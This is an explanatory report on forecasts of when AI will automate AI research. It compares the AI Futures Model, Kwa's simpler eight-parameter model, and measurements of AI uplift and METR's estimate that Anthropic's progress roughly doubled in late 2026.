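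Kokotajlo had said in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up a company's coders, if good data existed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made it their preferred method that August. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. If uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, then

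time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months for the uplift minus 1. Going from 2 to 20 therefore takes 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which put the AC in May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months to AC |
|---|---|
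| None | 21 |
| Uplift is now 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift is now 1.04 | 44 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An AC requires an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The least certain number is the current uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while staff surveys at Anthropic gave 4. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from those surveys, after a correction for an unusually strong model. If employees always exaggerate the benefit by the same factor, their answers still give the right doubling time. Kokotajlo chose 5 months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt believed uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

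The threshold is much less of a problem than it was for time horizons. The full model gives an uplift of 32 at the AC in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

The full model sets the difficulty of the coding tasks so that uplift has the right level and growth rate today, then calculates when AI can do all of them. Growth speeds up near the end as AI automates the last tasks and helps more with research, so the full model can give an earlier date for the AC than this formula does.

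A reader at AI Futures Project objected that speeding people up is different from replacing them. A company with no coders would get nothing from AI that only multiplies coders' output, however large the multiple. One of the forecasters replied that AI was already taking over more and more of the work and would probably continue until it could do everything, so the speedup is a reasonable sign of how close that point is. The reader later suggested that this sign could be wrong in either direction. The best coders might get far beyond 32 times their old speed before a manager could do without them, or managers might be able to give work directly to AI well before coders reached a 32-fold speedup.

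### Revenue, time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario

The August version can also predict the AC from revenue. Annual revenue at the leading AI company had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they guessed a company would have when it reached the AC. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implied that revenue would grow tenfold each year. But they expected a slowdown, so they used annual growth of 5 to 7 times.

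Readers trusted this method least. A company can raise its revenue without improving its AI, by selling more of its compute to customers or by signing deals that its own suppliers finance. Competition could also hold revenue down while AI improves. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue depends on more than capability and gives most weight to uplift.

The three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave similar AC dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The forecasters chose the settings for each method separately and tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland did see those of the simple uplift formula. They admit that they may still have leaned towards their existing views. The methods also share the model's assumptions about future compute, staff and AI's help with research, so a mistake in those assumptions would shift all three dates together.

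Kokotajlo also compared real events with the AI 2027 scenario. In April, he and his colleagues estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed, which put the AC in 2028. In August they estimated 70–90%, and at 75% the AC would arrive in mid-2027. This check doesn't depend on the model's equations, but it assumes that the scenario is roughly right about the later steps as well as the early ones.

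### Time to train the next model

Until August, the simulated company could use each new algorithm immediately. The August version simulates the training run of the company's leading model, so software improvements make AI more capable only after training. AI Futures Project reports that takeoff is somewhat slower in this version and that very fast takeoffs are less likely.

Retraining mattered less in Forethought's simulation, where training time shrinks as progress speeds up. The AI Futures Model could still be missing similar delays. Because the retraining problem was discovered late, Halstead thought there were probably others, so he set a minimum of six months from AC to TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations. He also set random upper limits of two, five or ten years on some simulations, to allow for AI helping to produce more chips.

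### How the forecasts changed

The table gives each forecaster's median after adjusting the model's output by judgement. The ranges for August are 80% intervals.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| January 2026, TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | – |
| April 2026, AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026, AC | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |
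| November 2026, SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

In December, Lifland set his AC date about a year and a half later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. AI Futures Project explains that he moved the TED-AI date earlier by the same amount because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

The April dates were earlier because time horizons had kept growing quickly with new models. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one. Both forecasters moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier.

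The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Before August, it was unclear whether the forecasts allowed for such delays. The supplementary notes implied that they did, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed none. If governments or companies do slow AI down, the dates would be later than these forecasts.

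The hand adjustments aren't always consistent with each other. A reader noticed that Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI was November 2028, a month before his median for the SAR, even though the SAR should come first. Presumably he moved TED-AI earlier by hand and left the SAR at the model's date.

### November's surprise

In their November update, Lifland and colleagues estimated from a METR report that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In response, the forecasters made several simpler extrapolations and kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate.

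| Method | Median date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth of software uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

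They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since a SAR must also qualify as an AC, Lifland's expected date for full coding automation had become at least two years earlier in the space of three months.

The February date deserves the least weight. The model gave the observation behind it less than a 4% chance, so only the most extreme simulations match it, and what makes them extreme may not be what happened at Anthropic. In most of these simulations, AI already had at least the median researcher's taste by September 2026. The forecasters got later dates when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because many of the February simulations had been growing too fast. They looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

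The simpler methods don't depend on those extreme simulations, and most still point to the second half of 2027. But they aren't independent, because several use Anthropic's reports about its own staff and research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence only about AI research. Getting from a SAR to TED-AI may require data from other fields, as Newman also argued. People with long timelines usually doubt this step more than any earlier one. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is another milestone on the same scale, so faster AI research automatically brings it closer. Tadepalli also suspects that growth in experiment compute explains much of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to it, and the forecasters' filter kept the wrong simulations.

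Sceptics and the forecasters disagree less than their median dates suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

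### Can one number describe research taste?

One of several objections to the model's treatment of taste came from a critic who doubted that taste keeps growing exponentially beyond the human range. Under the December settings, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as well, and nobody knows whether such an AI could find ideas that much better. Lifland replied that the full model includes an upper limit on taste, which makes growth slower than exponential. He also cited a survey in which twelve people compared researchers of different skill, and their answers implied that a standard deviation is worth about as much near the top of the human range as lower down. He warned against relying on so few answers, and they can't show what happens far above the best human.

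The same critic thought that averaging everyone's taste understates the influence of the best researchers, who set the direction for everyone else. Lifland agreed that a different kind of average would be better and said the forecasters had run out of time to change it. A more faithful version would have to track how much compute each researcher controls and allow for people and AIs who are good at choosing different kinds of experiments. If the best people matter more than the model assumes, an AI with median taste would help even less than the 12% calculated above, but one that surpassed the best people would help more than the model estimates.

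Another commenter questioned whether taste is a general ability. Researchers develop it by seeing which experiments work, and it becomes less reliable as the field moves on to new problems. An AI that made discoveries very quickly would also make its own experience out of date quickly, so it would need more experiments, and the chips to run them, to keep its taste. This seems like the most serious objection to taste-only acceleration, because in the model, taste improves with effective compute no matter how few new experiments the AI has seen. How serious it is depends on how well taste carries over from one problem to the next, which nobody has measured.

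### Which tasks should a time horizon measure?

The August forecasts still give some weight to the time-horizon method, and the switch to uplift only partly addresses critics' objections to it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those for Google's.

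A constant gap of that size would matter less than it appears to, because it amounts to a little over five doublings, or less than two years at Kokotajlo's rate of four months per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, so the gap is widening. If that continues, dates based on extending the benchmark trend will be increasingly too early.

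AI can also do better on some work than the benchmark trend suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take people years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted task length drops to hours or days. An AI's time horizon therefore depends on the kind of task and the reliability required, and the forecasters have to guess which horizon matters for replacing a company's coders.

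Kokotajlo listed further problems in December. The people METR timed for comparison were probably more skilled on the longer tasks, and METR's curve-fitting method can sometimes give a better AI a shorter time horizon. Longer tasks also cost far more to build and test on people, so he worried that METR would have to stop measuring by 2027, just when forecasters would most want to know whether growth was accelerating.

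He was also cautious about treating the faster growth since 2024 as the start of the acceleration that the model predicts, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time, including ones where nobody expected acceleration. He thought a likelier cause was that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which couldn't keep growing at that pace once it used most of their training compute. He expected the trend to slow in the next year or two, but by April the newest models had kept up the faster pace.

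Uplift avoids many of these problems, but the AC milestone is still hard to observe. No company will actually choose between firing all its software engineers and giving up AI, so two observers could disagree about whether the same company had an AC. When a reader pointed this out, one of the forecasters acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better definition, saying the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

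## Does a model with eight parameters give the same answer?

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and nobody has measured most of them. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worried that a model this complex could be too sensitive to its assumptions and too easy to fit to past data by accident. Kwa spent about 15 hours on a simpler model with eight parameters, which METR published in February 2026. It predicts only the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and it doesn't use time horizons.

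### Two equations

The first equation describes how fast software improves:

dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers and engineers, C is compute, and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and compute, respectively. As in the Jones equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

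People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI takes over half the tasks and the staff stays the same size, each remaining task can have twice as many people, so effective labour is L/(1−0.5), or 2L. The equation leaves out AI's own labour because Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it does it fast enough never to delay the other work. The remaining human tasks then limit the gain, as in Amdahl's law.

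The second equation says how f rises as AI improves:

f = σ(v × (ln(CS) − ln E))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CS is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The same rule is easier to read as odds:

f/(1−f) = (CS/E)^v

Once AI does most of the work, the human share halves each time effective compute grows by a fixed factor, but it never reaches zero. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, that factor is about seven.

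| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Software growth in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| f in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share, α/(α+ζ) | 12% to 35% |
| α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Staff | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

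Kwa calls these inputs educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. Each simulation draws the uncertain ones independently.

### Chips do most of the work

The midpoints of the ranges for labour's share and for α + ζ give an α of 0.21 and a ζ of 0.69. With those values, automation has a surprisingly small effect on research.

| Share of tasks automated | Effective labour | Research output |
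|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.6 |

Compute has a much larger effect. One year of 2.6-fold growth raises research output by a factor of 2.6^0.69, or 1.9, which is more than the company would gain by automating 90% of its tasks. More chips also allow larger training runs, so they raise effective compute, and therefore f, even if software doesn't improve.

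The middle values give a rough idea of where the date comes from. If f starts at 37.5%, its odds are 0.6, and they have to rise 165-fold, to 99, for f to reach 99%. With 1/v at 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. In January 2026 it was growing 5 × 2.6 = 13-fold a year, and at that rate it would reach that level in September 2031. The assumed slowdown in hiring and chips after 2029 delays this to about the end of 2032.

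Kwa's simulations give nearly the same answer, with a median date of late 2032 for 99% automation (one passage in the note gives mid-2032). In most of them, research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times today's, and software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient.

Most of the growth in research output comes from buying chips rather than from an intelligence explosion. With the middle values, output grows about 600-fold by 2035. Compute grows almost 1,000-fold, which multiplies output by about 115. Hiring multiplies it by another 1.7, and automation by another 3.

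### Which inputs move the date?

The median date depends most on v and β. For f to rise from 37.5% to 99%, effective compute needs to grow about 2,000-fold at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and about 2 billion-fold at the slow end. A high β delays the date because software improvements get harder to find sooner. But a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034, and 1/v must be above 3.6 for slow automation to move it to 2036.

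Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Few simulations have both, because the two are drawn independently. But if AI research turns out harder than expected, both could easily happen together, so the model probably understates the chance of a late date.

Labour's share of research has little effect on how much research output grows, because labour and compute grow by similar amounts. This is surprising, since much of the dispute over AI 2027 was about whether chips or people limit progress. In the middle case, effective labour grows about 2,600-fold by 2035, counting automation, while compute grows almost 1,000-fold. Research output then grows about 540-fold if labour's share is 12% and about 660-fold if it is 35%.

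For the same reason, how easily labour can replace compute matters little. One commenter reran the model with the most pessimistic assumption, that whichever of the two is scarcer sets research output, and the date became perhaps two years later. In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, where compute is fixed and labour grows explosively, the same assumption would have stopped progress almost at once.

The commenter then switched off software progress. The model still reached 99% automation by 2045, from more chips alone. This makes the S-shaped curve the most important assumption in the model, and there is little evidence for its shape. Kwa chose it because it is the simplest curve that stays between 0 and 1, and because it seems natural for each step in capability to remove a constant fraction of the remaining work. But Kwa estimated that the companies were no more than halfway up the curve in January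 2026. If the last tenth of research consists of the awkward tasks that Newman worries about, the curve could flatten long before 99%.

Testing the model on the past would help, but Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025. In reply to comments, Kwa offered a rougher check, which supposes that AI did 37.5% of the work at the start of 2026 and at most 20% a year earlier. The ratio of AI's share to the human share then rose at least 2.4-fold in a year. If effective compute grew 13-fold in the same year, 1/v is at most about 2.9, which is close to the middle of the range. Both percentages are guesses, so the check shows only that Kwa's guesses are consistent with one another.

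### Differences from the larger model

Kwa made several assumptions deliberately conservative, so that the forecast wouldn't depend on the most disputed parts of the AI Futures Model.

| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can more work on one task make up for less on another? | Slightly | No | Later |
| Can AI take over everything? | Yes, all coding | No, f only approaches 100% | Later |
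| Can capability growth accelerate without more inputs? | Yes | No | Later |
| Research taste | A separate skill that keeps improving | Left out | Later |
| Tasks AI has taken over | Can still hold research up at first | Never hold research up | Earlier |
| Labour and compute | Each limits the gain from the other | No limit | Earlier |

Kwa identifies only the choice in the last row as making the date earlier, but the choice in the row above must also make it earlier, because it gives the company unlimited AI labour on every automated task.

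The difference in the first row has a large effect on labour. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, effective labour is 100 times higher in Kwa's model, while the larger model's formula would make coding labour 1,000 times higher. The date changes much less because both models then apply strongly diminishing returns to labour.

Kwa leaves research taste out of the model, treating early taste as part of the planning that coding requires and ignoring what happens when taste becomes superhuman. The model can therefore be used to forecast when AI will take over research, but not how fast AI will improve afterwards.

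The model also can't produce a software intelligence explosion. For progress to accelerate on fixed hardware, r has to be above 1. Near full automation, research output rises with software efficiency to the power αv, so r is αv/β. The most favourable values in Kwa's ranges give 0.35 × 0.67 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.8. The middle values give about 0.1.

In the small model, a company with very little feedback from AI to AI research would still automate 99% of that research by the early 2030s, if chips and automation follow the assumed paths. That date is close to Lifland's December median of 2032 for the Automated Coder (AC), although automating 99% of all AI research is harder than automating all of coding.

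Kwa took the smaller model's structure and some of its inputs, including the approximate path of compute after 2030, from the AI Futures Model. Any errors in them would carry over, so the agreement between the two models is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that most of the larger model's detail wasn't needed to get a date in the early 2030s.

One of the larger model's authors thought that Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that the simulations implied more confidence than Kwa had overall. A commenter pointed out that the AI Futures Model's dates range so widely partly because nobody knows whether growth in time horizons will accelerate, and that removing this parameter doesn't remove the uncertainty. Kwa replied that uplift can be measured directly, which would avoid relying on the poorly understood link between time horizons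 and automation. That is a good reason to collect uplift data, which Kwa didn't have in February.

### How the January inputs have held up

Kwa's range for f implies that AI was worth having 1.33 to 2 times as many staff in January 2026. METR (2026) estimated from more than 5,000 transcripts of coding sessions that month that seven of its technical staff finished AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. That estimate doesn't contradict Kwa's range, because it leaves out work that people did without the coding agent.

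Evidence from later in the year is harder to reconcile with the model. In July, Kwa (2026) estimated from a rise in Anthropic's code output that coding agents made its researchers about 2.5 times as productive, or about 2 times if AI-written code was much wordier. If being 2.5 times as productive is equivalent to having 2.5 times the staff, f was 60%, which the model with middle values reaches in early 2027. But the July estimate is of how much faster researchers work, and a speedup helps more than the same multiple of staff. Under the AI Futures Model's square-root rule, working 2.5 times as fast is equivalent to having about 6 times the staff. That puts f at 84%, which the model doesn't reach until mid-2028.

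Compute was also growing slightly faster than Kwa had assumed, tripling every year according to the July note.

The best evidence on v would come from comparing older and newer AIs on the same work, as Kwa suggested in February. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. Researchers would need many more tasks to estimate v this way, because a speed-up on one task doesn't show how many others AI can take over.

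The model did worst on the pace of progress. In Kwa's sample runs, software efficiency grows slightly more slowly than exponentially, even as AI takes over more of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress was about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. In the model, effective compute grows only about a quarter faster at the end of 2026 than at the start, even with β at 0.3, the lowest value Kwa considered, and the other inputs at their middle values.

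In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's finding to tentatively estimate that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast. By the square-root rule, that speedup is equivalent to having 100 times the staff, which in Kwa's model means that f is already 99%. But Cotra describes researchers who do about ten days' work in a day, not AI that has taken over 99% of their tasks.

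If Cotra's estimate is roughly right, the most likely explanation is that AI also speeds up tasks it can't take over, an effect that Kwa's equations exclude. For example, a researcher may still make every decision but make them much faster with AI's help. Measured uplift would then overstate how much of the work AI can do alone, so estimating f by asking employees about their uplift, as Kwa proposes, would give dates that are too early.

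## What do measurements of the speed-up show so far?

Published estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development range from a factor below 1, meaning a slowdown, to about 13. They mostly measure different things, such as the time AI saves on a task, how much more productive staff think it makes them, how much code they write, or how quickly a company's models improve. A large gain on one measure can mean only a small gain on the next, because each successive measure also depends on something that AI has sped up less.

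For example, Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each of its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. The table shows how much that gain would speed up overall progress, assuming coding used to take half of researchers' time and AI helped with nothing else.

| Quantity | Calculation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Anthropic's figure | 8 |
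| Researchers' work as a whole (labour uplift) | 8^0.5 | 2.8 |
| Software progress (the progress multiplier) | 2.8^0.55 | 1.8 |
| Overall AI progress | (1.8 + 1) ÷ 2 | 1.4 |

The exponent of 0.55 is Greenblatt's rough estimate of how much research depends on labour, with compute making up the rest. The last step assumes, as AI 2027 does, that software accounts for half of AI progress.

### Time saved on tasks

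METR ran a randomized experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. AI has improved far too much since then for the 19% to matter today, but the mistaken belief still matters because many later figures depend on people judging their own speed.

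METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and described the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Developers from the original study now took about 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of 1.22. Newly recruited developers took only 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

These measurements are probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks. Because of this selection bias, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project treat 1.04 as a lower bound.

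METR's study of its own staff's coding transcripts, which gave speed-ups of 1.5 to 13, probably overstates the gain. People give AI the tasks it does well, including many they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher spends five minutes using AI to make a chart that would have taken an hour by hand. The task went 12 times as fast, but if the chart was worth only ten minutes of work, the real gain was a factor of 2.

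Giving everyone the same task avoids both biases. But METR's pilot of this method compared a newer AI with an older one, so its result of 1.8 shows how much AI had recently improved, not how much it helps in total.

### What staff say about themselves

In Anthropic's surveys, staff reported that their productivity had risen by a factor of 1.25 and, seven months later, by a factor of 4 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average had reached 12 by October in informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji. METR considered these polls very loose evidence.

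It isn't clear what people mean when they give such a number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt suggests a strict interpretation, in which a gain of 4 means that Anthropic would value its AI assistance as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI, including at thinking and in meetings. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely, and his own low-confidence guess was about 1.55. An employee who chose "4" may have been thinking only of coding, or of the tasks that went best.

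The measured speed-up also depends on which average is used. *wunan's Shortform* cites an Anthropic system card (a document describing a new model) in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2 but a mean above 3. A few very high answers can produce that difference. Those answers are weak evidence about the whole company's speed-up if everyone else still has to wait for slower colleagues.

METR had already criticized Anthropic's surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its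 own tests of the model.

METR also pointed to its earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately, which applies equally to the later figures of 4 and 12. Even the growth from one survey to the next may be exaggerated, because staff at a company that expects to automate research might become more optimistic over time.

### What eight times the code implies

Code output has the advantage that nobody has to guess it. In July, Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase to estimate labour uplift, starting from a simple formula:

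research value = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If other work stays the same, eight times the code makes researchers √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

Surprisingly, the answer in Kwa's argument hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other work. If coding is a poor substitute, researchers would spend most of the time they saved on other things, so they could produce eight times the code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, they would spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up would be enough.

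| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The elasticity of substitution between code and other research work cannot be zero. If it were, research would need the two in fixed proportions, and even instant coding would only double the amount of each, because it would free only half of researchers' time.

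The estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.83 reduces the real increase in Anthropic's code to about 4.4-fold and labour uplift to 2.1. If half of the remaining code were also worthless, labour uplift would fall to about 1.5.

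Much of the new code may be worth little to research. Some of it goes into products, and researchers may write some mainly because AI has made coding fun. A software developer who commented on Kwa's estimate said their team could now test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa thought an uplift below 2 was unlikely, because it would require at least one such problem to have a very large effect. Other METR staff disagreed, and one warned against changing one's mind so much because of a single measure.

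The trend is harder to dismiss. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, so wordier code probably explains little of the growth.

These figures are also consistent with Anthropic's estimate at the time, in the Mythos Preview system card, that the effect on overall progress was "well short of" a doubling. In the first table in this section, a labour uplift of 2.8 times speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.4.

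### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR came closer to measuring the quantity that the forecasting models need. It had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how fast the company's AI was improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. They also studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic showed them scores for unreleased models, but METR didn't ask to use those models itself.

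Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

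Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the data may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Including the unreleased models also makes a large difference. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Adding the unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well.

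For a forecast, the difference between 1.63 and 1.9 matters less than whether the faster pace lasts, because lasting faster growth brings later milestones closer every month, while a one-time jump does so only once. Part of the apparent acceleration may also be a return to normal, if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

All of this concerns tasks with clear instructions and easily graded answers. METR's public tests suggest that AI's judgement is improving less. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical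 arguments. Designing a useful test takes some of the same skill as choosing a useful experiment, so this is evidence that research taste lags behind coding. However, the evidence comes from very few tasks and doesn't cover Anthropic's strongest internal models.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed how uncertain this was. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

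If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI's contribution alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. That matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used in November. If software provides half of progress, this implies a progress multiplier of about 2.4, roughly half the 5 that AI 2027 assumes for a superhuman coder.

Cotra reverses the calculation to estimate labour uplift. If compute growth hasn't changed, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share in it. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10.

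Cotra notes that this labour uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported, but both numbers are rough. The estimate of 10 is also hard to reconcile with the code data. If AI helped only with coding, it would require a hundredfold increase in code per person, but Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the spring. Either AI now helps a great deal with the rest of research, or 10 is too high.

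Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI contributed less. If AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can use more experiments, so Anthropic has a strong reason to expand research compute proportionally. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this compute growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. A rough version of the calculation uses Greenblatt's exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the software gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

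METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this argument, because experiments are a separate use of chips. But a reason to buy more chips doesn't show that Anthropic bought them or could get them quickly enough. The company's figures for research compute would show whether it expanded. Whether the speed-up was "due to AI" also depends on what that phrase means, since on Tadepalli's account Anthropic expanded its research compute partly because AI had made that compute more valuable.

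### Signs of a bottleneck

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. People still led the research. AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest theories of a compute bottleneck are wrong, because progress doubled while the growth of compute stayed the same. That should not have happened if scarce chips prevented extra labour from helping much. He moved his forecast for full automation of AI research considerably earlier, but raised his probability of an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately, because he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

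The constant-elasticity formula shows how much the evidence can rule out. In that formula, ρ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other and a is the weight on compute. For software to improve 2.4 times as fast on the same experiment compute, labour uplift would have to be:

| Assumption | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| ρ = 0, a = 0.5 | About 6 |
| ρ = −0.4, a = 0.5 | About 10 |
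| ρ = −0.4, a = 2/3 | About 300 |

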